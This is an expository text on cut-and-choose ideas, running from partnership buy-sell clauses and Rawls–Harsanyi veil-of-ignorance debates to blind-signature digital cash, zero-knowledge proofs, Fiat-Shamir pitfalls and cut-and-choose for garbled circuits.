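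The ranking changed in an experiment with an asset whose value was hard to judge. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, Oechssler and Roomets (2023) gave 220 subjects in Heidelberg half shares in a bet that paid €20 or nothing, depending on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag. The subjects were not told the mix of colours. Each tried three methods: a shootout, an auction that set the price halfway between the two bids, and five minutes of free bargaining by chat.

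The auction did better than the shootout, but each gave the bet to the partner who valued it more in at most two thirds of cases, and both lost about 15–17% of the possible surplus. Free bargaining did worse, giving the bet to that partner less than half the time, mainly because 32% of the pairs never reached a deal. Earlier experiments with a similar bargaining procedure but without the unknown odds had agreement rates above 90%. So a clause that always ends in a deal is worth having, even if the bet sometimes goes to the partner who values it less.

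### Unequal access to cash

The basic guarantee assumes that Bob can afford to buy. Suppose the firm is worth 100 to each partner, but Bob can raise only 20. If Alice names a price of 25, Bob would make 75 by buying, but he doesn't have the money and has to sell, so Alice makes the 75 instead. Brooks and colleagues call such a price predatory and advise caution with these clauses when one partner is much richer than the other.

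They also list several replies to the objection. The contract can give the poorer partner time to find money, and practitioners consider 30 to 60 days reasonable. It can also let the buyer pay in instalments or out of the firm's future profits. Outside investors can help. A Canadian company called Shotgun Fund specialized in financing partners who faced such offers. Courts presume that buy-sell offers are fair, but a squeezed-out partner can still argue that the richer one broke a duty of loyalty.

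These replies work best when an outsider can see that the price is a bargain. A lender who can't tell whether the firm is worth 100 or 30 may not lend Bob the 25, and lenders are most likely to be unsure when only Alice knows the books. The right to buy is also worth little to Bob, even if he has the money, when only Alice can run the firm.

### Choosing the rules of a society

Philosophers and economists have applied the same idea to whole societies. Instead of setting a price before learning whether they will buy or sell, people choose social rules before learning whether they will be rich or poor. The economist John Harsanyi set out one version in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). Imagine choosing between two societies of n people, with an equal chance of being any one of them. Each position then has probability 1/n. If u₁ is how well life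 goes for the first person, u₂ for the second and so on, the value of the gamble is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

If a person has the same probability of occupying every position in a society, their expected utility is the society's average utility. Harsanyi therefore concludes that an impartial person who chooses rationally under risk will pick the society where average utility is highest. The argument requires a way to compare how well life goes for different people, and it requires the chooser to give every position the same probability.

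The philosopher John Rawls rejected that lottery in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims, as well as how likely each position is. Rawls thinks they have no good reason to treat all positions as equally probable. They choose once, for their whole lives, and some possible outcomes are intolerable. He argues that they should therefore use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Alice follows the same rule when she names 50. Rawls uses it to support a principle of economic inequality that applies only after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity are in place.

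Consider three possible economies, each with a poor, a middle and a rich third of the population:

| Economy | Poor third | Middle third | Rich third | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 110 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 50 | 90 | 55 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Rawls's rule selects C because its poorest members have 30. Harsanyi's choice depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If utility is proportional to income, he selects A. He also selects A if utility is the square root of income, since average utility is then about 7.3 for A, 7.2 for B and 6.3 for C. If extra income loses its value much faster, so that utility is −1/income, he selects B. With still greater aversion to low incomes, he would eventually select C, as Rawls does.

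Harsanyi thought the maximin rule was irrational. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he imagined someone in New York who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job there and a good one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so a person who looked only at the worst outcome would choose the dull job. Rawls replied that he intended the rule for the basic structure of society, not for everyday decisions. That weakens the example, but maximin would still prefer C to an economy where the poor third had 29 and everybody else had 500.

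Both men want the chooser to be impartial, so their disagreement is about how to choose under uncertainty. Someone who cares only about average income has no reason to reject A, much like the cutter who doesn't mind an uneven cut when a coin assigns the pieces.

### What people choose behind the veil

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students make this kind of choice for real money, in experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Each group studied several income distributions, discussed them and tried to agree on a principle. The options included maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, and maximizing the average subject to a guaranteed minimum. A random draw then assigned each student to an income class under the principle the group had chosen.

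About four in five groups chose the guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle. With a floor of 25, the guaranteed minimum selects B in the table above. Neither theory predicts this result directly, although it is consistent with Harsanyi's if the students strongly disliked low incomes. The stakes were also small, whereas Rawls's parties are choosing for their whole lives.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. They were then more likely than a control group to say that pushing was morally acceptable. The exercise had similar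 effects in questions about self-driving cars and charitable donations.

Weidinger and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one setup, a participant and three computer players gathered wood from fields with many or few trees, with help from an AI assistant. The participant chose whether the assistant should concentrate on the richest fields, which would raise the group's total, or help the worst-off player. Participants who didn't yet know their own field chose to help the worst-off player more often than those who knew it, and they mentioned fairness more often in their reasons. Participants' politics and attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference in choices.

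Both studies suggest that the veil makes people more impartial, but what they then choose seems to depend on the problem. In the footbridge case, somebody dies whichever option one picks, so the worst outcome is the same and maximin favours neither option. The obvious guide is then the odds, which Huang and colleagues gave their participants. The wood-gathering game offered a trade-off between raising the total and helping the worst-off player.

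### When the loser wants to reopen the deal

The uncertainty that makes people agree doesn't last. Once Alice and Bob know who is buying, or the rich know that they are rich, someone would gain by renegotiating. Rawls argued that the parties shouldn't agree to anything they couldn't live with in the worst position, and called the problem "the strains of commitment". He used it to argue against maximizing average utility, which might require the poorest to accept a miserable life so that others could have more. But the rich may also want to reopen a deal, and they usually have more power to do it.

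Weidinger and colleagues let participants choose again after learning their position, when some could gain by switching. Those who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to stick to their choice than those who had known it from the start. This is somewhat encouraging, but keeping one's word in a short online game means sacrificing very little compared with giving up a firm.

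A court can enforce a buy-sell clause against a partner who objects to the outcome. *Crain v. Northern* (Texas Business Court, 2026) concerned two co-owners of a group of companies. Northern served notice under their buy-sell clause, and Crain didn't respond. Crain later argued that Northern had himself broken the agreements and that Northern's valuation left out the potential profit from a development project. The court ordered Crain to go through with the deal and awarded Northern his legal fees, according to the Texas Judicial Branch's summary of the case. The clause already addresses complaints about a low price, since a partner who thinks the price is too low can buy at it instead of selling, provided he has the money.

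In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extreme profits, measured as a share of the world's total economic output. No company knew whether it would ever earn that much, so signing would cost little in expected profit. It might also win goodwill. But a promise is harder to enforce when it's made to the rest of humanity.

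In one illustrative schedule, a company would give away nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion would owe $9 billion on the second band and $200 billion on the third, or about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies could make the commitment legally binding. But enforcing it would require someone with the right and the resources to sue what would by then be one of the richest companies in history.

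No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust has since taken up the wider question of how to share the gains from AI.

The closest thing to a real trial is probably OpenAI's cap on profits. In 2019, the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, when enormous profits looked much more plausible, it replaced the capped structure with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough, so it will still benefit from a windfall. But it gave up its claim to everything above the cap before any investor had reached the cap.

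## Digital cash and zero-knowledge proofs: opening some sealed messages at random

If a bank signs digital banknotes and records their serial numbers, it can work out where each customer spends money, because it recognizes the numbers when shops deposit the notes. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a way for the bank to sign notes without seeing their numbers. But if the bank can't read the notes it signs, it needs another way to check that a customer who withdraws $1 isn't getting a note for $1,000.

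### Signing a note without reading it

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. In the RSA system, the bank publishes a large number N and keeps its prime factors secret. All the arithmetic is modulo N, which means keeping only the remainder after division by N. Anyone can cube a number modulo N, but nobody knows a practical way to find cube roots without the factors. The bank therefore signs a number by taking its cube root, and a shop checks the signature by cubing it.

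A customer, Alice, gets a blind signature as follows:

1. She picks a random serial number x and hashes it to get m = f(x).
2. She picks a random number r and sends the bank B = r³m mod N.
3. The bank takes $1 from her account and returns the cube root of B, which is r times the cube root of m.
4. She divides by r, which leaves the cube root of m. This is the bank's signature on a number it has never seen.

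Without the hash, anyone could forge a note by picking a signature first and cubing it to get a matching serial number.

As a toy example, let N = 55, m = 7 and r = 3. Alice sends 24, the remainder when 27 × 7 = 189 is divided by 55. The bank returns 29, whose cube leaves the remainder 24. Dividing by 3 modulo 55 gives Alice 28, whose cube leaves the remainder 7, as it should.

When a shop later deposits note 7, the bank can't connect it with the 24 it signed, because any other note would also have produced 24 with some value of r. For example, note 8 would have produced it if Alice had used r = 42. More computing power therefore doesn't help the bank.

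### Opening all but one

The simplest way to fix a note's value is to use a different signing key for each denomination, as Chaum suggests in *Achieving Electronic Privacy*. A note signed with the one-dollar key is worth a dollar, whatever Alice wrote on it. The bank needs to check the contents only if they matter, for example when the amount is part of the message.

Alice prepares k notes for $1, each with its own serial number, and blinds them separately. The bank picks k − 1 of them at random and asks for their blinding factors to read them. If they are all for $1, it signs the remaining note unread. In an example from Purdue University lecture notes, Alice prepares 100 money orders for $1,000 each and goes to jail if any of the 99 opened ones is wrong.

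The bank opens all but one of the k notes at random, so if Alice includes one false note, it passes with probability 1/k. If she includes two, the bank is certain to open at least one of them. Alice discards the opened notes because they are no longer private.

A 1% chance of success may still be too high. If Alice writes $1,000 on a $1 note, she gains about $10 on average, so a fine slightly above $10 would make the attempt unprofitable. If she writes $1 million, the fine has to exceed $10,000. The bank could ask for more notes, but it would need a million per withdrawal to cut the chance to one in a million.

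### Catching someone who spends a coin twice

Alice can also copy a valid note and spend it in two shops. If every shop checks each note with the bank before accepting it, the second shop will refuse the copy, but such checks were expensive in the 1980s. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) presents a scheme that doesn't need them. Alice stays anonymous unless she spends the same note twice, in which case the bank can identify her.

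Alice splits her account number into two halves. Suppose the account number is 1011 in binary. She picks a random string, say 0110, as the first half. To get the second half, she flips each digit of the account number where the random string has a 1, which gives 1101. Each half on its own is just random digits, but anyone who has both can undo the flips and recover the account number.

1. Alice prepares k blinded candidates. In each, she splits her account number in a fresh random way and commits to the two halves separately.
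2. The bank picks half of the candidates at random, has Alice open them, and checks that they contain her account number.
3. It signs the remaining k/2 candidates together as a single coin.
4. When Alice pays a shopkeeper, Bob, he sends her a random string of k/2 binary digits. For each candidate in the coin, she opens the first half of her account number if his digit is 1 and the second half if it is 0.
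5. Bob later sends the coin and her answers to the bank, which pays him.

If Alice spends the coin again, the second shopkeeper sends a new random string. Wherever the two strings differ, the bank receives both halves and can read her account number. Two random strings are identical with probability 2^(−k/2), which is just under one in a million when k is 40.

Alice might try to avoid this by putting a wrong account number in some of the candidates. Chaum and colleagues state that if more than a fraction ε of them are badly formed, the bank catches her with probability 1 − e^(−cεk), for some constant c. If b candidates are bad, the chance that the bank opens none of them is at most 2^(−b). With 40 candidates, the two shopkeepers' strings must then agree on the 20 − b well-formed candidates in the coin, which has probability 2^(−(20 − b)). The product is at most 2^(−20), so she does no better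 than if all her candidates were well formed.

This protects much better than opening 39 notes out of 40, which lets a false note through one time in 40. Here the coin contains 20 candidates, and one good candidate can be enough to identify her. To make them all useless, she would have to falsify exactly the 20 that the bank leaves sealed, and her chance of guessing those is about one in 138 billion.

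The scheme assumes that the shopkeepers are honest. Suppose Alice pays Bob and then tells a dishonest shopkeeper, Charlie, what Bob asked and what she answered. Charlie sends the bank the same record as Bob. The bank knows that one of them is lying but can't tell which, and it can't identify Alice because it has only one half of each account number. Chaum and colleagues fix this by giving every shopkeeper a different permanent string, chosen so that any two strings differ in many places. To stop Alice from spending the coin twice in the same shop, part of the challenge has to stay random, or the shopkeeper has to keep a list.

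A dishonest bank could also frame Alice, since it already knows her account number. To prevent this, Alice puts fresh random numbers alongside the account number in each candidate and signs commitments to them. She reveals k/2 of these secrets when she withdraws the coin and no others if she spends it only once. If the bank can produce k/2 + 1 of them, she must have spent the coin twice, provided that nobody can break her signature or the commitments.

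This scheme identifies a double spender only after the shops have handed over the goods, so the bank still has to find her and make her pay. Chaum later proposed putting a tamper-resistant chip in each customer's payment card to prevent double spending. By 1992, his company DigiCash had installed equipment that let people in two Amsterdam office buildings pay for photocopies and coffee with digital notes.

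### Proving a claim by answering one of two questions

Alice's privacy in the cash scheme depends on never opening both halves of the same candidate. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) applies the same principle to proofs. Suppose Alice has a map of 100 towns and claims to know a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along the map's roads that visits every town exactly once. A proposed route is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a route on every large map that has one. Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows a route without showing it to him.

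They repeat the following round several times:

1. Alice secretly puts the names of the towns into 100 numbered boxes in random order. For each of the 4,950 pairs of boxes, she prepares another box that contains a 1 if a road joins the two towns and a 0 if not. She locks all the boxes and gives them to Bob.
2. Bob tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for the map or the route.
3. If he asks for the map, Alice opens every box, and he checks that they describe the right roads. If he asks for the route, she opens only the 100 pair boxes along it. He checks that they all contain a 1 and form a single loop through all the numbered boxes. The town names stay locked.

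On a computer, commitments replace the locked boxes.

If Alice doesn't know a route, she can prepare for only one of the two questions, like the bluffing prover in Brassard and colleagues' puzzle protocol. If she scrambles the real map, she can't show a route, and if she invents a map that is just one big loop, she can't show that it is the real map. If she could answer both questions about the same boxes, she could read the town names along the loop and would know a route. Her chance of passing is therefore at most 1/2 per round and 2^(−n) after n rounds, or about one in a thousand after ten.

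An earlier protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson needs far more rounds. The prover claims she can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. In each round, she seals a freshly shuffled colouring and the verifier checks one link. A cheater may have only one bad link, so in a network with 1,000 links, it takes about 6,900 rounds to reduce her chance of passing to one in a thousand. Blum also gives a two-question version for colouring, in which ten rounds are enough.

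### Why the answers reveal nothing

If Bob asks for the map, he sees the roads he already knew about, with the towns in random order. If he asks for the route, he sees a loop through numbered boxes. Because Alice shuffled the towns, every possible loop is equally likely, so he learns nothing about the real route from the one he sees. He could have produced either answer himself. But Alice has to reshuffle every time, since Bob would learn the route if he got both answers about the same boxes.

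Blum turns this into a proof that the exchange is zero-knowledge, however Bob chooses his questions. Bob can play both parts alone. He tosses a coin to decide whether to lock up the real map or an invented loop, then chooses a question as he would with Alice. The locked boxes give no hint of what is inside, so half the time he chooses the question he can answer. Otherwise, he erases the round and tries again. After an average of two tries per round, he has a record that looks just like a conversation with Alice. He could learn anything from this record that he could learn from talking to her.

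Bob can't use a record of the conversation to convince anyone else, because he could have faked it. Bob himself is convinced only because he knows he chose the questions after Alice locked the boxes.

The argument is harder to make if Alice hands over the boxes for all the rounds at once and Bob then asks all his questions together. Bob can fake 20 rounds one after another in about 40 tries, but faking them together in the same way takes about a million, because he has to guess all 20 questions correctly in a single try. Blum wrote that he didn't know how to prove this faster version zero-knowledge, though that doesn't mean it leaks anything.

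The method also works beyond maps. Blum shows that anyone with a proof of a theorem in a standard logical system can convert it into a two-question protocol of this kind. The verifier learns that the theorem is very probably true, that the prover almost certainly knows a proof, and that the proof is no longer than a certain length.

### When the prover gets the questions from a hash

A live exchange convinces only the person asking the questions, and both parties must be present. Fiat and Shamir's *How To Prove Yourself* (1987) removes the need for a verifier to ask questions. Alice prepares the commitments for all the rounds, hashes them together with the message she wants to sign, and reads the digits of the hash as the questions. She then publishes the commitments and her answers. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that she answered the right questions.

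She can't choose the questions directly, because changing any commitment gives a completely different hash. But if she doesn't know a route, she can guess the questions, prepare boxes to match, and compute the hash. If the guess was wrong, she can start again as many times as she likes, and nobody sees the failed attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, she needs 1/ε attempts on average. The chance that at least one of T attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With an error of one in a thousand, she needs 1,000 attempts on average, and 3,000 attempts give her a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In a live exchange, she would fail 999 times out of 1,000, and the verifier would see each failure.

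| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected private attempts | Time at a million attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2^(−20) | About 1 million | About 1 second |
| 2^(−32) | About 4.3 billion | About 72 minutes |
| 2^(−72) | About 4.7 × 10²¹ | About 150 million years |

Fiat and Shamir considered a 2^(−20) chance of successful cheating, about one in a million, low enough for most live identity checks, since nobody would present a forged passport at an airport with those odds. Even if a failed attempt costs the forger only a $1 smart card, each success would cost about $1 million in cards. For signatures, they called for a chance of 2^(−72) or lower, because a forger can test attempts in private. Computers have become much faster since then, and 128 two-question rounds are now a common choice.

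A signature made this way can't be zero-knowledge in the strict sense, because if Bob could produce convincing records by himself, he could forge Alice's signature. Fiat and Shamir instead argue that seeing her signatures doesn't help anyone forge new ones, as long as factoring large numbers is hard and the hash behaves like a random function.

### Mistakes in real systems

Software developers have sometimes overlooked private retries. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov describe an example in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*. Software from Zengo, Axelar, ING Bank and others lets several parties share the key to a cryptocurrency fund. To save time, the developers replaced many two-question rounds with a single round that had an enormous number of possible questions, expecting that false claims would almost never pass. But an attacker could construct a false claim that passed for one question in 2^32. In a live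 exchange, the first failure would have exposed the attacker. Because the software chose the question by hashing, the attacker could retry in private until the claim passed, then work out the shared key from a few signatures.

The order of hashing matters too. Suppose Alice hashes the first round's commitment to get the first question, answers it, and only then moves on to the second round. If she is cheating, she can retry each round separately, which takes about two attempts per round. Twenty rounds take about 40 attempts, compared with about a million if she has to commit to all of them before hashing.

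SnarkJS, a popular software package for zero-knowledge proofs, had a different flaw from May 2021 to May 2023. In one of its proof systems, most of the questions depended only on the prover's latest message. A cheater could fix a late message first, compute the question that followed from it, and then choose the earlier messages to fit that question. Nearly 5,400 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used the package, but Nguyen and colleagues knew of no losses.

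## Computing on two parties' private data: checking some garbled circuits and using the rest

A zero-knowledge proof protects one party's secret, but sometimes both parties have secrets. Suppose Alice and Bob each own a bakery and are wondering whether to merge. Neither wants to admit interest unless the other is interested too. They could each whisper yes or no to a trusted friend, who would announce "yes" only if both had said yes. If Bob said no, he would learn nothing about Alice's answer.

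Secure two-party computation replaces the friend with a protocol. The two parties compute a function of their private data and learn only the output and whatever it implies. One of the main methods is the garbled circuit, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. It works well if both parties follow the rules, and for about a decade cut-and-choose was the leading way to protect it against a party that breaks them.

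### A locked table for each gate

The bakers' question is a single AND gate, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0. Alice garbles it as follows:

1. She picks two random keys for each input and for the output, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Call them A0 and A1 for her own input, B0 and B1 for Bob's, and C0 and C1 for the output.
2. For each combination of inputs, she locks the correct output key with the two matching input keys.
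3. She shuffles the four locked rows and sends them to Bob, along with the key for her own answer. The key is a random string, so he can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.
4. Bob gets the key for his answer by oblivious transfer, a procedure that gives him one of two keys without letting Alice learn which one he took.
5. He now has one key for each input, so he can unlock exactly one row. Alice has told him how to recognize C0 and C1, so he can read the result.

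| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Keys that lock the row | Key inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A0 and B0 | C0 |
| 0 | 1 | A0 and B1 | C0 |
| 1 | 0 | A1 and B0 | C0 |
| 1 | 1 | A1 and B1 | C1 |

In a larger circuit, the key Bob gets from one gate's table becomes an input key for the next gate, so he can work through the whole circuit without learning any of the intermediate values. A common test case is AES, a standard encryption method, with Alice holding the secret key and Bob the message. The AES circuit has about 6,800 gates that need a table.

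But Bob can't see what Alice has locked in the rows. If she puts C1 in all four, he will think they both said yes. She can gain more by cheating on a larger circuit. Suppose the circuit takes both bakeries' accounts and should output only whether a merger would pay. She could instead garble a circuit that outputs whether Bob is behind on his rent, and learn this when he tells her the result.

To check the table, Bob would need both keys for every input. He would then know which of Alice's keys stands for 0 and which for 1, so he could read her answer as soon as she sent its key. A circuit opened for checking therefore can't be used on private data.

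### Making many copies and opening some

The solution is for Alice to garble the same function many times, with fresh keys each time. Lindell and Pinkas (2011), in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, describe a protocol that works roughly like this:

1. Alice sends Bob s garbled circuits.
2. Bob picks half of them at random, and Alice gives him what he needs to unlock every row in those.
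3. If any opened circuit is wrong, he stops.
4. Otherwise, Alice sends the keys for her input in the remaining circuits. Bob evaluates them all and takes the result that most of them give.

Honest copies always agree, so if two circuits give different results, Bob knows that Alice has cheated. He still takes a majority vote, because stopping at this point may give away part of his data.

Suppose Alice makes one bad circuit, which gives the correct result if the first bit of Bob's input is 1 and a random result if it is 0. Half the time, Bob doesn't open this circuit. If he stopped whenever the results disagreed, Alice would then learn that his first bit is 0 if he stopped and 1 if he carried on. He therefore has to use the majority result and not tell Alice about any disagreement. Stopping in step 3 is safe because neither his choice of circuits nor what he finds in them depends on his input.

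### How many copies a majority needs

When Bob opens half of the circuits, he evaluates the other s/2. To avoid being outvoted, Alice needs about half of those to be bad, so she makes s/4 bad circuits. With fewer she can't affect the vote, and with more she is likelier to be caught. The formula for the boxes of dressings gives the chance that Bob opens none of the bad ones:

C(3s/4, s/2) / C(s, s/2).

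For large s, the numerator grows roughly like 2^(0.689s) and the denominator like 2^s, so Alice's chance is about 2^(−0.311s). Lindell and Pinkas use 128 circuits to reduce this to 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. The bound they had proved for their 2007 protocol was much weaker and would have required 680 circuits for the same guarantee.

Opening exactly half isn't quite the best choice. If Bob opens too few circuits, bad ones get through easily, but if he evaluates too few, Alice needs only one or two bad ones to win the vote. Both effects already appear with ten circuits:

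| Circuits opened | Circuits evaluated | Bad circuits needed for a majority | Chance that Bob opens none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 16.7% |

*Two-output Secure Computation With Malicious Adversaries* (shelat and Shen, 2011) shows that opening three fifths of the circuits is best when there are many of them. Alice's chance then falls to about 2^(−0.32s), so each additional circuit multiplies it by roughly 4/5. Opening three fifths only reduces the number of circuits from 128 to 125. It also adds about 2% to the computing work, because checking a circuit means unlocking every row, while evaluating it means unlocking only one per gate.

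### When one good circuit is enough

Majority voting requires many circuits because Alice can cheat successfully with a fairly small number of bad ones. Lindell (2015), in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, makes cheating much harder by letting Bob use disagreement between the circuits' outputs, which he previously had to ignore.

If two evaluated circuits disagree, Bob holds both the key for 0 and the key for 1 for some part of the output. Correctly built circuits would never give him both, so having both proves that Alice cheated. The parties then run a second, much smaller secure computation. Bob enters the proof if he has one and random digits if he doesn't. If the proof is valid, he receives Alice's entire private input and computes the correct result himself; otherwise, he receives nothing. Alice can't tell which happened, so she learns nothing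 about his data from this step.

Bob has to choose which circuits to open before the second computation, but Alice opens them only afterwards. Opening a circuit shows Bob both output keys, and all the circuits use the same ones. If Alice opened any of them earlier, Bob could fake a proof and learn her input.

A single good circuit among those Bob evaluates is now enough to protect him. To cheat, Alice has to make every circuit he evaluates bad and every circuit he opens good. Bob tosses a coin for each of the s circuits to decide whether to open or evaluate it, so there are 2^s equally likely patterns, and only one matches what she prepared. Her chance of cheating successfully is therefore 2^(−s), or 2^(−40) with 40 circuits.

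The second computation still uses majority voting, with about three times as many copies, but its size depends only on the length of Alice's input. In the AES example, each copy has 128 gates that need a table. The main circuits and the second computation have about 288,000 gates in total, compared with 850,000 for 125 full circuits. Lindell estimates that the old method is faster only when the main circuit has fewer than about 192 gates.

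*Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2013) reaches a similar error probability by having both parties garble circuits. Each party opens half of the other's circuits and evaluates the rest. They accept a result only if at least one circuit from each party gives it. An honest party's circuits are all good, so they can give only the correct result. The cheater again has to make every evaluated circuit bad, and succeeds with probability 1/C(s, s/2), where s is the number of circuits each party makes.

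| Method | What the cheater needs | Chance of cheating | Circuits for 2^(−40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open half, take the majority | About half of the evaluated circuits bad | 2^(−0.311s) | 128 |
| Open three fifths, take the majority | About half of the evaluated circuits bad | 2^(−0.32s) | 125 |
| Both parties garble (Huang and colleagues) | All evaluated circuits bad, all opened ones good | 1/C(s, s/2) | 44 from each party |
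| Recover the cheater's input (Lindell) | All evaluated circuits bad, all opened ones good | 2^(−s) | 40, plus the small computation |

Parties who only want to deter cheating, and not rule it out almost completely, can manage with far fewer.

### Opening is cheaper than evaluating

These comparisons count every circuit equally, but Alice doesn't have to send the circuits that Bob opens. She can generate each circuit from a short random seed and first send only a hash of the circuit. If Bob chooses to open it, she sends the seed, and he rebuilds the circuit and compares the hashes. She sends the whole circuit only if he evaluates it. For AES, Zhu and colleagues calculate that evaluating a circuit takes about 4,500 times as much bandwidth as opening one.

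Alice should therefore prepare many circuits, and Bob should evaluate only a few. He should also keep the number he will evaluate secret, because if Alice knows it, she can make exactly as many bad circuits as she needs.

Zhu and colleagues treat this as a game. Take the version in which one good evaluated circuit is enough. Alice prepares n circuits, of which b are bad, and x_b is the probability that Bob decides to evaluate exactly b circuits. She wins only if he evaluates b circuits and they are precisely the bad ones, which has probability

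x_b / C(n, b).

Bob wants this to be at most a limit ε, whatever b she chooses. If opening a circuit takes 1 unit of resources and evaluating one takes r units, he uses an average of n + (r − 1) × (the average number he evaluates) units. He should therefore give as much probability as the limit allows to evaluating one circuit, then to evaluating two, and so on, until the probabilities add up to 1.

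Suppose ε is 1%, r is 10 and Alice prepares 13 circuits. Bob can evaluate one circuit with probability 13 × 1% = 13%. There are 78 possible pairs, so he can evaluate two circuits with probability 78 × 1% = 78%. He evaluates three with the remaining probability of 9%. If Alice makes one bad circuit, her chance of success is 13%/13 = 1%. If she makes two, it is 78%/78 = 1%, and if she makes three, it is about 0.03%.

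| Bob's plan | Circuits prepared | Circuits evaluated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each circuit | 7 | 3.5 on average | 38.5 |
| Evaluate a fixed number | 15 | 2 | 33 |
| Choose the number at random | 13 | 1, 2 or 3 | 30.6 |

Preparing any other number of circuits makes the random plan use more resources. (The example excludes opening all 13, which would leave nothing to evaluate. Zhu and colleagues allow this, but with a probability below 2^(−40) in their realistic cases.) Most of the reduction comes from preparing more circuits and evaluating fewer, and choosing the number at random adds a little more.

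The savings are larger when ε is 2^(−40). If evaluating a circuit takes 100 times as much bandwidth as opening one, Alice should prepare 180 circuits, and Bob should evaluate seven of them about 96% of the time. This uses 57% less bandwidth than tossing a coin for each of 40 circuits. At much higher ratios, the bandwidth falls to about a tenth of what the coin-tossing method uses.

The time saved depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues measured how long it took to open and evaluate a circuit with 31 million gates on two Amazon servers. At 10 megabits per second, they estimated a speedup of 76% for this version and 106% for majority voting. At 1 gigabit per second, the speedup was 12% for majority voting and zero for this version, because sending a circuit took hardly longer than checking it.

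### Preparing circuits for many runs

If Alice and Bob want to compute the same function many times with different data, they can check the circuits for all the runs together. Alice prepares one large pool of circuits, and Bob opens some to check them. He then shuffles the rest into groups called buckets and uses one bucket for each run. If every bucket contains at least one good circuit, he gets the right result in every run.

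Suppose they want 1,000 runs. Alice prepares 7,500 circuits, Bob opens 2,500, and he sorts the other 5,000 into buckets of five. If she makes exactly five bad circuits, he opens none of them about 13% of the time. But they also have to end up in the same bucket, which has a probability of

1,000 / C(5,000, 5),

or about one in 26 trillion. More bad circuits are likelier to fill a bucket but also likelier to be found. Her best choice is 14 or 15, which gives her about one chance in four trillion of corrupting even a single run.

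This takes 7.5 circuits per run instead of 40. Zhu and colleagues report that earlier batching methods needed fewer than eight per run over 1,000 runs. By also accounting for the fact that opening a circuit takes less work than using it, they saved roughly another 20–80%, depending on the setting. LEGO protocols apply the same idea to single gates, which the parties check in bulk and then join into a circuit.

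### Cheating outside the circuits

Even if every circuit is correct, Alice can still cheat with the keys, for example by sending keys for different inputs in different copies. Suppose the agreed function lets her look up one of Bob's answers to a yes/no questionnaire, and he evaluates five circuits. If she looks up a different question in each, the majority result tells her whether he answered yes to most of the five, which no single look-up would reveal. Opening circuits doesn't catch this, because she supplies her input only for the circuits that he evaluates.

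Lindell and Pinkas prevent it by giving her keys a common structure. She picks a secret number a for each possible value of each of her input bits, and a secret number r for each circuit. Her key for that value in that circuit is a hash of g^(ar), where g is a public number and nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponents in the arithmetic used. At the start, she publishes g^a for every value and g^r for every circuit, which fixes all her keys without revealing them. When Bob opens a circuit, she reveals its r, which lets him compute all her keys for that circuit but none for the others. For the circuits he evaluates, she gives a zero-knowledge proof that her key for each input bit uses the same a in every circuit.

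This was a big improvement on their 2007 protocol, which used separate commitments to check that her inputs matched. An implementation with 160 circuits and 128 input bits used more than three million of these commitments.

Alice can also cheat in the oblivious transfer that gives Bob his keys. She offers him the correct key for 1 but a useless one for 0. If his bit is 0, he can't evaluate the circuits and has to stop, so she learns his bit from whether he finishes. Checking circuits doesn't catch this attack, called selective failure, because she can supply the correct keys for every circuit he opens.

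One early remedy replaced each of Bob's input bits with several random bits that combine to give it. Alice could still make him stop, but whether he stopped no longer depended on his real input. This made the circuit much larger. According to shelat and Shen, a comparison of two 16-bit numbers grew from 16 gates to several thousand.

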